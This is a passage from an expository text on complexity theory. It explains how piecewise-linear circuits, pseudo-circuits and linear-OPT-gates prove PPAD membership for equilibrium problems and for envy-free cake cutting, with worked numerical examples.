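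Products also break the last step of the membership proof, which used a small enough ε to get an exact fixed point. Nash equilibria of three-player games involve products because a player's expected payoff multiplies the probabilities of the other two players' choices. Etessami and Yannakakis construct three-player games with strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching, yet some probability differs by nearly 1 from its value in the only true equilibrium. This happens even when ε is so small that writing it down takes exponentially many digits.

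Whether a problem involves multiplying unknowns often depends on how we state it. With piecewise-constant densities, the value of a piece of cake is a sum of constants times lengths, which the circuit can compute. In a market, an agent's spending on a good is the price times the quantity, both of which are unknown, but a reformulation can sometimes remove this product.

Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, show how this can work in a problem from game theory. Two players move between states, and in each state one of them chooses the action. Future payoffs count for less than present ones. The problem is to find an equilibrium in which the players' choices depend only on the current state. The variables in the natural update rule are the probability of each action and the value of each state to each player. In a state where player 1 chooses, the value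 to player 2 is an average over the actions, weighted by player 1's probabilities, so the rule multiplies variables by each other.

Hansen and Nie remove the probabilities from the circuit. In a state where player 1 chooses, they let player 2's value be any number between the lowest and highest that player 1's best actions give. They then take a fixed point over the values alone. Once the values are known, probabilities that produce them can be found by solving linear inequalities. This puts the two-player problem in PPAD, and an earlier hardness result makes it PPAD-complete. The method works only when there is one other player, because a single set of probabilities can produce any one average in the allowed range but may not produce two required averages at once. Hansen and Nie also construct three-player games whose only equilibrium of this kind is irrational, so the exact three-player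 problem can't be in PPAD.

### Pseudo-circuits and the Heaviside step

Many existence proofs in economics let each agent pick a best option, and best options can change abruptly. Høgh gives a minimal example, in which an agent picks a number y between 0 and 1 to maximise xy. The best choice is 0 if x is negative and 1 if x is positive, and every choice is equally good if x is 0. This is the Heaviside step, with the whole interval [0, 1] allowed at the jump. No PL circuit can compute it from x, because PL circuits compute only continuous functions.

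A membership proof only uses the circuit at its fixed points, so its outputs elsewhere don't matter. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues therefore define a pseudo-circuit as a PL circuit F that takes the ordinary inputs x and some auxiliary variables z between 0 and 1, and returns an answer y and new values for the auxiliary variables. We count y as an output for x only if the circuit returns the auxiliary variables unchanged, so that F(x, z) = (y, z). There may be several such outputs for the same x.

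The pseudo-circuit for the Heaviside step has a single auxiliary variable:

F(x, z) = (z, min(1, max(0, z + x))).

It returns z and moves z up or down by x, keeping z between 0 and 1. The table shows this for three values of z.

| x | New value if z = 0 | New value if z = 0.4 | New value if z = 1 | Values of z that stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | only 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | all from 0 to 1 |
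| −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | only 0 |

When x is 0.3, z rises until it reaches 1, and when x is −0.3, z falls until it reaches 0. The fixed values of z are exactly the agent's best choices. The function is continuous in x and z, and the jump appears only in the set of fixed points. Away from a fixed point, the answer can be wrong. For example, when x is 0.3 and z is 0.4, the circuit returns 0.4, although the best choice is 1.

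The values between 0 and 1 are necessary. Suppose a good is worth 1/2 per unit to a buyer, who can buy up to one unit, and its price per unit equals the amount z that the buyer demands. The buyer treats the price as given and gains x = 1/2 − z per unit. If z is 1, buying makes a loss, so the best choice is 0. If z is 0, buying makes a profit, so the best choice is 1. Neither 0 nor 1 is therefore a fixed point. In the pseudo-circuit, the new value is min(1, max(0, z + 1/2 − z)) = 1/2, so the only fixed point is z = 1/2, where the buyer is indifferent and demands half a unit.

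To use a pseudo-circuit inside a larger circuit, we add its auxiliary variables to the larger circuit's inputs and outputs. At a fixed point of the enlarged circuit, every auxiliary variable is unchanged, so all the pseudo-circuits inside it give correct answers. The solution map then discards the auxiliary variables. The enlarged circuit is still a PL circuit, so the theorem of Etessami and Yannakakis applies to it.

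Existence proofs usually handle such choices with Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that assign a set of points to each point, provided the sets are nonempty and convex and don't change too abruptly. A fixed point of such a map is a point that belongs to the set assigned to it. Nash's shortest proof that equilibria exist applies Kakutani's theorem to the players' sets of best responses. If we can build a pseudo-circuit for such a map, the existence proof becomes a proof of membership in PPAD.

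### The general recipe

A membership proof of this kind has four steps:

1. Choose a closed, bounded and convex domain whose points encode candidate allocations, if necessary together with prices or other quantities.
2. Write an update rule that maps the domain to itself and is meant to change every unfair candidate.
3. Build the rule from PL gates and pseudo-circuits, in polynomial time.
4. Prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can turn every fixed point into a fair allocation.

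Two agents and a cake make a simple example, although they do not need such machinery. Let V be the first agent's valuation from the beginning of this section. The domain is the interval [0, 1], whose points are the possible positions t of the cut. The rule compares the two pieces from the first agent's point of view and moves the cut towards the one that is worth more:

t ↦ min(1, max(0, t + 1 − 2V([0, t]))).

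The end points are not fixed, since the rule sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. At any other fixed point, 1 − 2V([0, t]) is 0, so the first agent values both pieces at 1/2. This happens at t = 1/3. To decode the fixed point, we give the second agent the piece it prefers and the first agent the remaining piece, so neither agent is envious. Any envy-free divisions with other cuts are not fixed points, but we need to find only one division.

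A plausible rule can fail at the last step of the recipe. In the earlier example of a fixed order without an envy-free division, the agent on the left cares only about the right half of the cake, and the agent on the right values the cake evenly. A rule could still increase t by the left agent's envy and decrease it by the right agent's envy, again keeping t between 0 and 1. This rule needs only PL gates, so it must have a fixed point, which is t = 2/3. At this cut, each agent values their own piece at 1/3 and the other piece at 2/3, so they envy each other equally and the two adjustments cancel. Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point for any continuous rule, so the proof of fairness has to come from the rule's design.

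When all four steps succeed, they show at once that a fair allocation exists, that some fair allocation has rational coordinates if the decoding preserves them, and that finding one is in PPAD. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues compare this with two older approaches. In one, the author places an approximate version of the problem in PPAD and then rounds an approximate solution to an exact one, which usually takes a rounding argument made for that particular problem. The other approach writes the problem as a linear complementarity problem, which asks for non-negative vectors y and v such that

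My + v = q and y · v = 0

for a given matrix M and vector q. The second condition means that, in each position, y or v must be 0. Carlton Lemke's algorithm from 1965 solves many such problems by following a path, but the path can also run off to infinity without reaching a solution. Each new membership proof therefore has to show that this cannot happen, and the proofs became longer as the markets became more general.

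In 2011, Vijay Vazirani and Yannakakis called piecewise-linear circuits a promising approach for markets, but they did not see how to build a piecewise-linear function whose fixed points are the equilibria, even when the agents' utilities are piecewise linear. This is difficult because each agent solves an optimisation problem with many goods and a budget, while the Heaviside step handles only a choice between two options. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues overcame this difficulty with the linear-OPT-gate, a pseudo-circuit that solves linear programs.

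## Putting each agent's optimisation inside the circuit

To turn an existence proof based on best choices into a proof of PPAD membership, we need a pseudo-circuit that finds those choices. The Heaviside step is enough for two options. With ten goods, a budget and a limit on the amount of each good, the best choice depends on all the prices and limits, and a tiny change in one price can shift much of the budget from one good to another. The linear-OPT-gate handles such choices by solving linear programs and some other convex problems, and a circuit can use it like a max or min gate.

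### What the gate computes

The linear-OPT-gate solves problems of the form

minimise f(x; c) subject to Ax ≤ b and −R ≤ xⱼ ≤ R for every j.

Here x is a list of n variables, and each of the m rows of A gives one constraint. Whoever builds the circuit fixes the matrix A and supplies a PL pseudo-circuit for the subgradient of f. The vectors b and c and the number R are gate inputs, which other parts of the circuit may compute. If some point satisfies all the constraints and f is convex in x, the gate outputs an optimal solution, which can be any of the optimal solutions if there are several. Otherwise the output can be anything.

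A subgradient of f at x is a vector v such that f(z) ≥ f(x) + v·(z − x) for every feasible point z. Where f is smooth, this is the ordinary gradient, and at a kink there may be several subgradients. The function f need not be piecewise linear. For example, the objective of a linear program, f(x; c) = c·x, multiplies inputs by variables, which a PL circuit cannot do, but its gradient is just c. The gate can also minimise (x − c)², since the gradient, 2x − 2c, is linear.

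The membership proof for two-player games is short. Given the opponent's probabilities, a player's best response maximises the sum of yⱼvⱼ, where yⱼ is the probability of strategy j and vⱼ is its expected payoff. This is a linear program, since the only constraints are that the yⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. The gradient of its objective is the list of payoffs vⱼ, which are linear in the opponent's probabilities. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use one gate for each player. At a fixed point both players are playing best responses, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The gate does not apply to three-player games, because the expected payoffs then contain products of the opponents' probabilities.

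A gate may have several valid outputs, so an input to the circuit is a fixed point if some valid choice of gate outputs reproduces it, even if other valid choices do not. The theorem of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues guarantees that such a fixed point exists. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If one player shows heads with probability 1/2, every strategy is a best response for the other, but the only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability 1/2.

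### How the gate works

The gate keeps a candidate solution x and a multiplier μᵢ between 0 and 1 for each constraint aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, where aᵢ is the i-th row of A. Both are auxiliary variables, with x rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. The circuit does the following:

1. Compute a subgradient v of f at x.
2. Replace each μᵢ with min(1, max(0, μᵢ + aᵢ·x − bᵢ)).
3. Using the old values of μ, replace x with Π(x − εv − Aᵀμ), where ε is a small positive constant and Π cuts off every coordinate at −R and R.

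The second step applies the Heaviside pseudo-circuit to aᵢ·x − bᵢ. At a fixed point, μᵢ is therefore 1 if x violates constraint i, 0 if the constraint holds strictly, and anything from 0 to 1 if it holds with equality. In the third step, −εv moves x in a direction that tends to lower f, and −Aᵀμ moves x towards satisfying the constraints it violates. PL gates are enough for these steps because ε and the entries of A are constants.

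Take the problem of minimising −x on [−1, 1] subject to x ≤ 0.4, whose solution is 0.4. The subgradient is −1 and A is the single number 1, so the updates are

x ↦ min(1, max(−1, x + ε − μ)) and μ ↦ min(1, max(0, μ + x − 0.4)).

If x lies strictly between −1 and 1 and does not change, then μ = ε. If ε is also less than 1, μ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so μ stays fixed only when x = 0.4. Neither end point is fixed in this case, because at x = −1, μ must be 0 and x increases by ε, and at x = 1, μ must be 1 and x drops to ε.

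| ε | Fixed values of x | μ | Is the constraint x ≤ 0.4 satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | all from 0.4 to 1 | 1 | only at 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | no |

With ε = 1.5, the objective moves x up by 1.5 in each round, while the constraint can move it down by at most 1. The point therefore ends up at the edge of the interval, x = 1, which is a fixed point but not a solution.

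As with the earlier function on [0, 1], repeating the updates does not lead to the fixed point, even with a good value of ε. If x and μ differ from their values at the fixed point by s and t, then after one round they differ by s − t and s + t, unless one of them reaches a limit. Until that happens, the distance to the fixed point grows by a factor of √2 each round.

### Why a feasible fixed point is optimal

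Suppose x is a fixed point that satisfies all the constraints. We can treat the bounds −R ≤ xⱼ ≤ R as 2n further constraints, whose multipliers measure how much Π cuts off. The equation x = Π(x − εv − Aᵀμ) then becomes

εv + Σ μᵢaᵢ = 0,

where every μᵢ is non-negative and is positive only if aᵢ·x = bᵢ. Apart from the factor ε, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for a minimum under constraints.

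For a convex function, the conditions are enough to prove that x is optimal. Let z be any other feasible point. Taking the inner product of the equation with z − x gives

εv·(z − x) = Σ μᵢ(aᵢ·x − aᵢ·z) = Σ μᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ·z) ≥ 0.

Since ε is positive, v·(z − x) ≥ 0, so f(z) ≥ f(x) by the definition of a subgradient. This argument works for every positive ε, so the size of ε matters only for making x feasible.

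### Why a small ε makes the fixed point feasible

Suppose instead that x is a fixed point that violates some constraints. Consider all the constraints that x violates or meets with equality, and let z be the closest point to x that satisfies them. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points from z to x. We again take the inner product of the fixed-point equation with z − x and divide by the distance between the two points. Every violated constraint has a multiplier of exactly 1, and no other term in the sum is negative, so

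Σ aᵢ·u ≤ −εv·u ≤ εK,

where the sum is over the violated constraints that z meets with equality, and K is an upper bound on the length of v. The left side measures how strongly these constraints move x back towards z, and the right side limits how strongly the objective can move it away.

To rule this out, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues compute a positive number γ, depending only on A, that is smaller than the left side for every infeasible x. Setting ε = γ/K then contradicts the inequality. Such a γ exists because z is the closest point to x, so u is a combination Σ λᵢaᵢ, with non-negative coefficients, of the rows for constraints that z meets with equality. If the smallest value of the left side over all such u, for a given set of constraints, were 0, then some u would have aᵢ·u = 0 for every row in its combination. Then u·u = Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·u) would also be 0, which is impossible because u has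 length 1.

A single lower bound covers all of the exponentially many sets of constraints, so the builder does not have to go through them. For each set, the smallest value is within a factor of √n of the optimal value of a linear program with short coefficients. That optimal value is a positive fraction of limited length, so it cannot be arbitrarily small.

ε may have to be very small. Suppose we want to maximise x₁ subject to 0.001x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and 0.001x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The feasible points form a thin wedge with its tip at (0, 0), which is the solution. A point (t, 0) with t > 0 violates both constraints. Their corrections to x₂ are −1 and +1, which cancel, and together they reduce x₁ by only 0.002. If ε is greater than 0.002, the objective increases x₁ by more than the constraints reduce it, and (R, 0) is an infeasible fixed point.

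The values of b and c can change while the circuit runs, so ε must work for all of them. The number γ does not depend on b. K depends on how large c can be, but the circuit has a bounded domain and the output of every linear-OPT-gate stays within fixed limits, so the builder can bound the inputs of each gate in turn. All these numbers have polynomial length, so replacing every linear-OPT-gate with ordinary gates takes polynomial time.

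Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2022) built an earlier gate for FIXP in *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization*. It uses a weight that varies with x instead of ε, which requires multiplying two variables.

### Constraints that apply only under a condition

Some existence proofs need rules that apply only in certain situations, such as "if demand for this good is too low, its price must be small". We can express such rules as a feasibility program, which asks for an x with −R ≤ xⱼ ≤ R for every j such that

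if hᵢ(y) > 0, then aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, for i = 1, …, m.

Here y is a list of gate inputs and each hᵢ is a PL circuit. To solve the program, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues minimise the total penalty

Σ max(0, hᵢ(y)) · max(0, aᵢ·x − bᵢ).

A term is positive only if its condition holds and x violates the corresponding constraint. So if the program has a solution, the minimum penalty is 0, and every point with a penalty of 0 is a solution.

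The penalty multiplies variables by each other, but the gate needs only a subgradient, which is the sum of max(0, hᵢ(y)) · H(aᵢ·x − bᵢ) · aᵢ, where H is the Heaviside step. Each term still contains a product of the form s·H(t), with s non-negative. A second linear-OPT-gate computes this product by maximising t·w over w between 0 and s. The optimal w is s if t is positive, 0 if t is negative, and any number from 0 to s if t is 0.

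For example, in one game, three players sit in a circle and each chooses a number from 0 to 1. A player must choose 0 if the number of the player on the left is above 1/2, and 1 if it is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, any choice is allowed. Each player's rule is a feasibility program with one variable, so the game has an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1/2, because if any player chose another number, the rules would force 0s and 1s around the circle and contradict that choice.

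The conditions must be strict inequalities. Suppose we could require x = 1 whenever y ≥ 0 and x = 0 whenever y < 0. If another part of the circuit set y = 1/2 − x, then x = 1 would make y negative and force x = 0, while x = 0 would make y positive and force x = 1. The circuit would have no fixed point, although each rule can always be satisfied on its own.

Hansen and Nie use feasibility programs to find a value for player 2 in the range that player 1's best actions allow. Their circuit goes through the actions one by one, keeping track of player 1's best payoff so far and a value z for player 2. If the next action is worse for player 1, z stays the same. If it is better, z becomes player 2's value for that action. If it is equally good, z can be any number between its old value and player 2's value for that action. Suppose three actions give player 1 payoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 and give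 player 2 values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. Then z starts at 0.2, changes to 0.9, and ends anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

Each of these steps has only one unknown, so Hansen and Nie also build it directly from max and min gates. Let p and q be the payoffs of two actions to player 1, and r and s their values to player 2. If p is greater than q, the circuit should move z towards r, so the direction depends on the signs of both p − q and r − s. The product (p − q)(r − s) would give this direction, but PL gates cannot compute it. They can compute max(0, min(p − q, r − s)), which is positive exactly when both differences are positive, and four such terms cover all the cases.

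### Making sure that the conditions do not conflict

A feasibility program is useful only if it always has a solution. In many applications the unknowns are numbers w₁, …, w_m that add up to 1, and each must be at least ρᵐ/m for some constant ρ between 0 and 1. Each conditional constraint requires w_k ≤ ρ·w_l, for some k and l, when its condition holds. These constraints define a directed graph with an arrow from k to l whenever the corresponding condition holds. If the graph has no cycle, the program has a solution.

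To construct it, let d_k be the number of arrows on the longest path that starts at k, and set

w_k = ρ^(d_k) / (ρ^(d₁) + … + ρ^(d_m)).

If there is an arrow from k to l, the longest path from k is at least one arrow longer than the longest path from l, so w_k is at most ρ·w_l. The lower bound also holds, because no path has more than m arrows and the denominator is at most m. For example, suppose ρ = 0.1 and there are arrows from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3. The longest paths from 1, 2 and 3 have 2, 1 and 0 arrows, so w_1, w_2 and w_3 are about 0.009, 0.090 and 0.901.

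A cycle can make the program unsolvable. With arrows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 1, w₁ would be at most 0.1w₂ and therefore at most 0.01w₁, which is impossible for a positive number. Cycles cannot occur if every condition compares two entries of the same list of numbers, such as the excess demands for the goods in a market, because a cycle would require an entry to be greater than itself.

### A checklist for using the gate

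To use the gate in a membership proof, we do not need to know how it works inside. For an optimisation problem, it is enough to check the following:

- The feasible set is bounded and is never empty, whatever inputs the gate receives.
- The objective is convex in the gate's own variables, and a PL pseudo-circuit computes a subgradient. For a maximisation problem, the objective must be concave.
- Gate inputs appear only on the right-hand side of the constraints, never as coefficients of the variables.

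For a feasibility program, we check that a solution always exists, that only gate inputs appear in the conditions, and that the constraints follow the last rule above. An equality constraint counts as two inequalities, which is allowed even though no point satisfies both strictly.

The rule about the right-hand side is necessary. Suppose a gate could minimise x subject to a·x ≥ 1 and −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, where a is an input between 1 and 2. Its output would be 1/a. Doubling this output and feeding it back in as a would give the earlier map, which has √2 as its only fixed point and which no PL circuit can compute. The construction fails for this gate because it would have to multiply a by x and by μ.

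This rule often matters in markets. An agent who buys amounts xⱼ at prices pⱼ has the budget constraint Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ B, in which the prices are gate inputs that multiply the variables. The usual solution is to use the money spent on each good as the variables, so that prices are no longer coefficients in this constraint.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues leave open whether a similar gate could help with approximate versions of problems that have only irrational solutions. They say it is unclear whether the gate itself should be approximate, because approximate market equilibria usually relax the balance of supply and demand but still require each agent's bundle to be optimal.

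### Functions with exponentially many pieces

So far, the input has listed every piece of an agent's valuation. A Boolean circuit can describe a function with far more pieces than anyone could list. The circuit takes a whole number k in binary and returns a whole number f(k), also in binary. Connecting neighbouring values with straight lines gives a piecewise-linear function g. With 100 input bits, g can have about 10³⁰ pieces. A linear complementarity problem with a variable for each piece would take exponential time just to write down.

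Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show how to compute g(x) with a PL pseudo-circuit, using techniques that John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani developed for quadratic programs. The circuit first finds the bits of the whole part of x using Heaviside steps. With three bits, it checks whether x is above 4, subtracts 4 if so, and repeats this with 2 and 1. For x = 5.3 the bits are 1, 0 and 1, which is 5 in binary. It then runs the Boolean circuit on these bits, with min for AND, max for OR and 1 − a for NOT, and does the same for 6. Finally, it combines the results:

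g(5.3) = 0.7·f(5) + 0.3·f(6).

The last step multiplies two numbers that both depend on x, but one of them is available in binary. A linear-OPT-gate can multiply a variable a by a bit, because this only requires choosing between a and 0. Multiplying each result by the corresponding power of 2 and adding them up gives the full product.

This method can fail when x is a whole number. At x = 4, for example, the first Heaviside step may return any value from 0 to 1, and the Boolean circuit gives meaningless results on an input such as 0.37. The pseudo-circuit therefore extracts the bits and does the calculation twice, once with x shifted up by 1/4 and once with x shifted down by 1/4. It uses the first result if the fractional part of x is below 1/2 and the second if it is above. The shifted value it relies on is then not a whole number, apart from small corrections at the ends of the range. At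 the switching points both results are correct, so any mixture of them is too.

When g is a step function, the same approach can compute z·g(x/y) for variables x, y and z with 0 < y ≤ 1. Comparing x with 4y, 2y and y gives the bits of the whole part of x/y without any division. In a market, x can be the money an agent spends on a good and y the good's price, so that x/y is the quantity bought. The function g can then represent how the value of an extra unit changes with the quantity. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use this to prove PPAD membership for markets where the agents' utilities have exponentially many pieces.

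The method does not extend to z·g(x/y) when g consists of sloping lines. Interpolating between two values of f would then require multiplying the fractional part of x/y by z, and neither number is available in binary. Firms whose production functions have exponentially many pieces seem to require such a product, and it is still open whether finding an equilibrium with such firms is in PPAD.

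## Proving membership for cake cutting and rent division

There are two quite different proofs that contiguous envy-free cake cutting is in PPAD. One follows a path through a fine grid of divisions to an almost envy-free one, then shifts the cuts to remove the remaining envy. The other describes the envy-free divisions as fixed points of a PL circuit with linear-OPT-gates, and with a small change it also works for rent division.

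A cake shared by two agents will serve as an example for both proofs. Agent 1 has density 1 everywhere. Agent 2 has density 3/2 on the left half and 1/2 on the right half. If the cut is at t, agent 1 values the left piece at t and is indifferent between the pieces at t = 1/2. Agent 2 values the left piece at 3t/2 when t ≤ 1/2, and is indifferent at t = 1/3. For every cut from 1/3 to 1/2, agent 2 can take the left piece and agent 1 the right piece without envy. Both agents want the right piece if t < 1/3 and the left piece if t > 1/2.

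We say that an agent prefers a piece if no other piece is worth more to them, so an agent prefers several pieces if they tie for most valuable. A division is envy-free if we can hand out the pieces so that every agent gets one they prefer.

### Labelling a grid of divisions

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the lengths of the pieces from left to right. They are non-negative and add up to 1, so the possible divisions form a simplex, which is a line segment for two agents and a triangle for three. At its j-th corner, piece j is the whole cake. Forest Simmons found the following argument in 1980 but shared it only with a colleague, and Su published it in 1999.

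1. Divide the simplex into small cells and assign an owner to every grid point, so that the n corners of each cell belong to n different agents.
2. Label each grid point with the number of a piece that its owner prefers in that division.
3. Find a cell whose corners have all n labels.

Harold Kuhn's grid makes the first step easy. All cuts lie at multiples of 1/m, and the corners of a cell are a starting grid point and the points reached by moving each cut to the right by 1/m, one cut after another. Each move raises the sum of the cut positions, measured in grid steps, by 1, so the sums at a cell's corners are n consecutive whole numbers. Their remainders on division by n are all different, so the remainder can determine each corner's owner.

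Sperner's lemma guarantees that the third step succeeds if no grid point has the label of an empty piece. The hungriness condition ensures this by requiring that no agent ever prefers an empty piece. Additive valuations always satisfy the condition, because when a cake worth 1 is divided into n pieces, at least one piece is worth 1/n or more, while an empty piece is worth 0.

In a cell with all the labels, the n agents prefer n different pieces, each in a slightly different division. We choose one corner of the cell and give every agent the piece they preferred at their own corner. Each end of a piece moves by at most 1/m between two corners of a cell, so if no density exceeds D, the value of the piece changes by at most 2D/m. Therefore, no agent's envy exceeds 4D/m.

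With m = 10, the example has eleven grid points. Suppose agent 2 owns 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, agent 1 owns the others, and an indifferent owner chooses the left piece.

| Cut | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | alternating |
| Preferred piece | right | right | right | right | left | left | left |

The label changes between 0.3 and 0.4, so agent 1 gets the right piece and agent 2 the left. A cut at 0.4 leaves nobody envious. With a cut at 0.3, agent 2 values the left piece at 0.45 and the right at 0.55, so agent 2 envies agent 1 by 0.1.

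Simmons finished with a limit argument. As the grid gets finer, the divisions it produces have at least one limit point, which is exactly envy-free by continuity. Stromquist's proof has the same structure but uses a lemma about coverings of the simplex instead of Sperner's lemma. But a limit argument does not give a reduction, because the exact division may not lie on any grid in the sequence.

Xiaotie Deng, Qi Qi and Amin Saberi therefore stopped at a finite grid in *On the Complexity of Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2009), and proved that finding an ε-envy-free contiguous division is in PPAD. In *Hardness of Approximate Sperner and Applications to Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2024), Gao, Roghani and colleagues point out that finding a cell with all the labels was the first problem proved PPAD-complete. To reduce cake cutting to this problem, we need only a small circuit that computes the label of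 any grid point. The circuit finds the point's owner from the cut positions and compares the owner's values for the n pieces. If ε has polynomially many bits, m does too, so every grid point can be specified with polynomially many bits.

### Rounding to an exact division

Goldberg and colleagues turn an almost envy-free division into an exactly envy-free one when the densities are piecewise constant. They adapt the linear program that Etessami and Yannakakis used to get from an almost fixed point to an exact one. The program keeps the order of the agents and confines each cut between the nearest breakpoints of any agent's density on either side, so that the value of every piece stays linear in the cut positions. It minimises z, an upper bound on every agent's envy towards every other agent.

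Suppose we start from the cut at 0.3, with agent 2 on the left. The nearest breakpoints are 0 and 1/2, and the program is

minimise z subject to 0 ≤ t ≤ 1/2, 1 − 3t ≤ z, 2t − 1 ≤ z and 0 ≤ z.

The second constraint bounds agent 2's envy and the third bounds agent 1's. The minimum is 0, and every t from 1/3 to 1/2 attains it.

This works only if the starting division is good enough. At t = 0.4 with the agents in the opposite order, each agent values their own piece at 0.4 and the other piece at 0.6, so this division is 0.2-envy-free. The program now minimises the larger of 1 − 2t and 3t − 1. Both equal 0.2 at t = 0.4, so the program returns the cut it started with. Moving the cut cannot reduce the envy because the agents are on the wrong sides.

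A small enough ε rules out such dead ends. Suppose the numerators and denominators of all densities and breakpoints are at most M, where M is at least 3, and each density has at most k blocks. Goldberg and colleagues show that the smallest possible z is a fraction whose denominator is at most M^(20kn). So if the starting division has less envy than 1/M^(20kn), the minimum must be 0.

In the example, M = 3, k = 2 and n = 2, so the bound is 3⁻⁸⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻³⁹. An envy of 0.1 was small enough here, but the general bound has to cover the worst case. A grid that guarantees this bound has about 9 × 10³⁸ steps, but a cut position takes only 130 bits to write down. The instance map can therefore describe the grid in polynomial time, and the solution map solves one linear program. Together, the two maps prove that exact contiguous envy-free cake cutting is in PPAD.

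### Preferences as a flow

The circuit proof starts from a graph with an edge between each agent and every piece that agent prefers. A division is envy-free exactly when this graph has a perfect matching, which pairs every agent with a different piece that the agent prefers. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues look for the matching by sending one unit of flow from each agent to the pieces.

The circuit's variables are the division x, a capacity c_ij for each agent i and piece j, and a flow y_ij from agent i to piece j. Let u_ij(x) be agent i's value for piece j in the division x. With piecewise-constant densities, a PL circuit computes this value from the positions of the piece's two ends. Linear-OPT-gates then solve three kinds of linear program:

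1. The capacity program for agent i maximises Σⱼ c_ij · u_ij(x), where the numbers c_ij are non-negative and add up to 1 over the pieces.
2. The flow program maximises the total flow Σ y_ij subject to 0 ≤ y_ij ≤ c_ij. Each agent sends at most 1 and each piece receives at most 1.
3. The division program maximises Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ, where the lengths xⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. Here rⱼ = max(0, 1 − Σᵢ y_ij) is the unclaimed part of piece j.

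The capacity program puts an agent's capacity only on pieces the agent prefers. If there are several, it may split the capacity among them in any way. The flow program searches for a way to satisfy all the agents at once. If the flow program leaves a piece partly unclaimed, that piece is probably too small, so the division program moves cake towards it.

All three types of program meet the conditions for the linear-OPT-gate. The capacities appear in the flow program only as upper bounds on the right-hand side of its constraints. The values u_ij(x) and the unclaimed parts rⱼ appear only in objectives, as the gradients. For ten agents, the circuit needs twelve programs and 210 variables, not counting the gates' auxiliary variables.

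The division program is the new part. In their earlier proof for FIXP, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues replaced each length xⱼ with

(xⱼ + rⱼ) / (1 + r₁ + … + rₙ),

which also moves cake towards unclaimed pieces but divides by a variable. A PL circuit cannot do this, so Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues introduced the division program for the PPAD proof. The earlier version also allowed a flow of up to c_ij + 1/n³ along each edge, because the gate for FIXP needs a point that satisfies the inequalities strictly. The linear-OPT-gate does not need this slack.

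Douglas Woodall built a similar graph of agents and pieces in 1980 and applied Brouwer's theorem to it. But one step of his construction is discontinuous, so an arithmetic circuit cannot compute it.

### Why every fixed point is envy-free

Suppose x, c and y form a fixed point, so each is an optimal solution of its program given the others. We first show that the total flow is n.

If the total flow is less than n, some piece has an unclaimed part. The division program gives positive length only to pieces with the largest rⱼ, so every nonempty piece has rⱼ > 0. At least one agent i sends less than 1. Since this agent's capacities add up to 1, there is a piece j with y_ij < c_ij. Agent i prefers piece j because c_ij is positive, so the hungriness condition implies that piece j is nonempty and therefore has room for more flow. We could then increase y_ij slightly without violating any constraint,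 which contradicts y being a maximum flow.

The total flow is therefore n, and each agent sends exactly 1. A theorem that Philip Hall proved in 1935 states that all agents can get different pieces they prefer unless, for some k, a group of k agents prefers fewer than k pieces between them. Any group of k agents sends k units of flow, all of it to pieces that at least one of them prefers. Each piece receives at most 1 unit, so there must be at least k such pieces. All agents can therefore get different pieces they prefer, which means the division x is envy-free.

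The solution map keeps x, computes which pieces each agent prefers, and finds a perfect matching with a standard polynomial-time algorithm. The flow does not always give the assignment directly. For example, if three agents all have density 1 everywhere and the pieces have length 1/3, each agent may send 1/3 of a unit to every piece, for a total flow of 3 that does not determine who gets which piece.

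Every envy-free division also corresponds to a fixed point. We give each agent a capacity of 1 on the piece they receive and send one unit of flow along it. No piece remains unclaimed, so the objective of the division program is 0 for every division, which makes the current one optimal.

In the example with two agents, three cuts show how the programs behave.

| Cut | Agent 1's values (left, right) | Agent 2's values (left, right) | Unclaimed parts (r₁, r₂) | Optimal cuts for the division program |
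|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.7 | (1, 0) | only 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | (0, 0) | all from 0 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | (0, 1) | only 0 |

With the cut at 0.4, agent 1 sends one unit to the right piece and agent 2 sends one unit to the left. Every cut, including 0.4, is then optimal for the division program, so 0.4 is a fixed point. With the cut at 0.6, both agents have all their capacity on the left piece, which can take only one unit. The right piece is unclaimed, and the division program gives it the whole cake. This moves the cut to 0, so 0.6 is not a fixed point.

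At t = 1/2, agent 1 is indifferent and may put capacity a on the left piece and 1 − a on the right. Agent 2 wants only the left piece. The flow program fills the left piece and leaves an amount a of the right piece unclaimed. The cut therefore stays at 1/2 only if a = 0, so the fixed point also determines how agent 1 breaks the tie. Similarly, agent 2 must put all their capacity on the left piece at t = 1/3. The cuts at fixed points are thus exactly those from 1/3 to 1/2.

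### Comparing the two proofs

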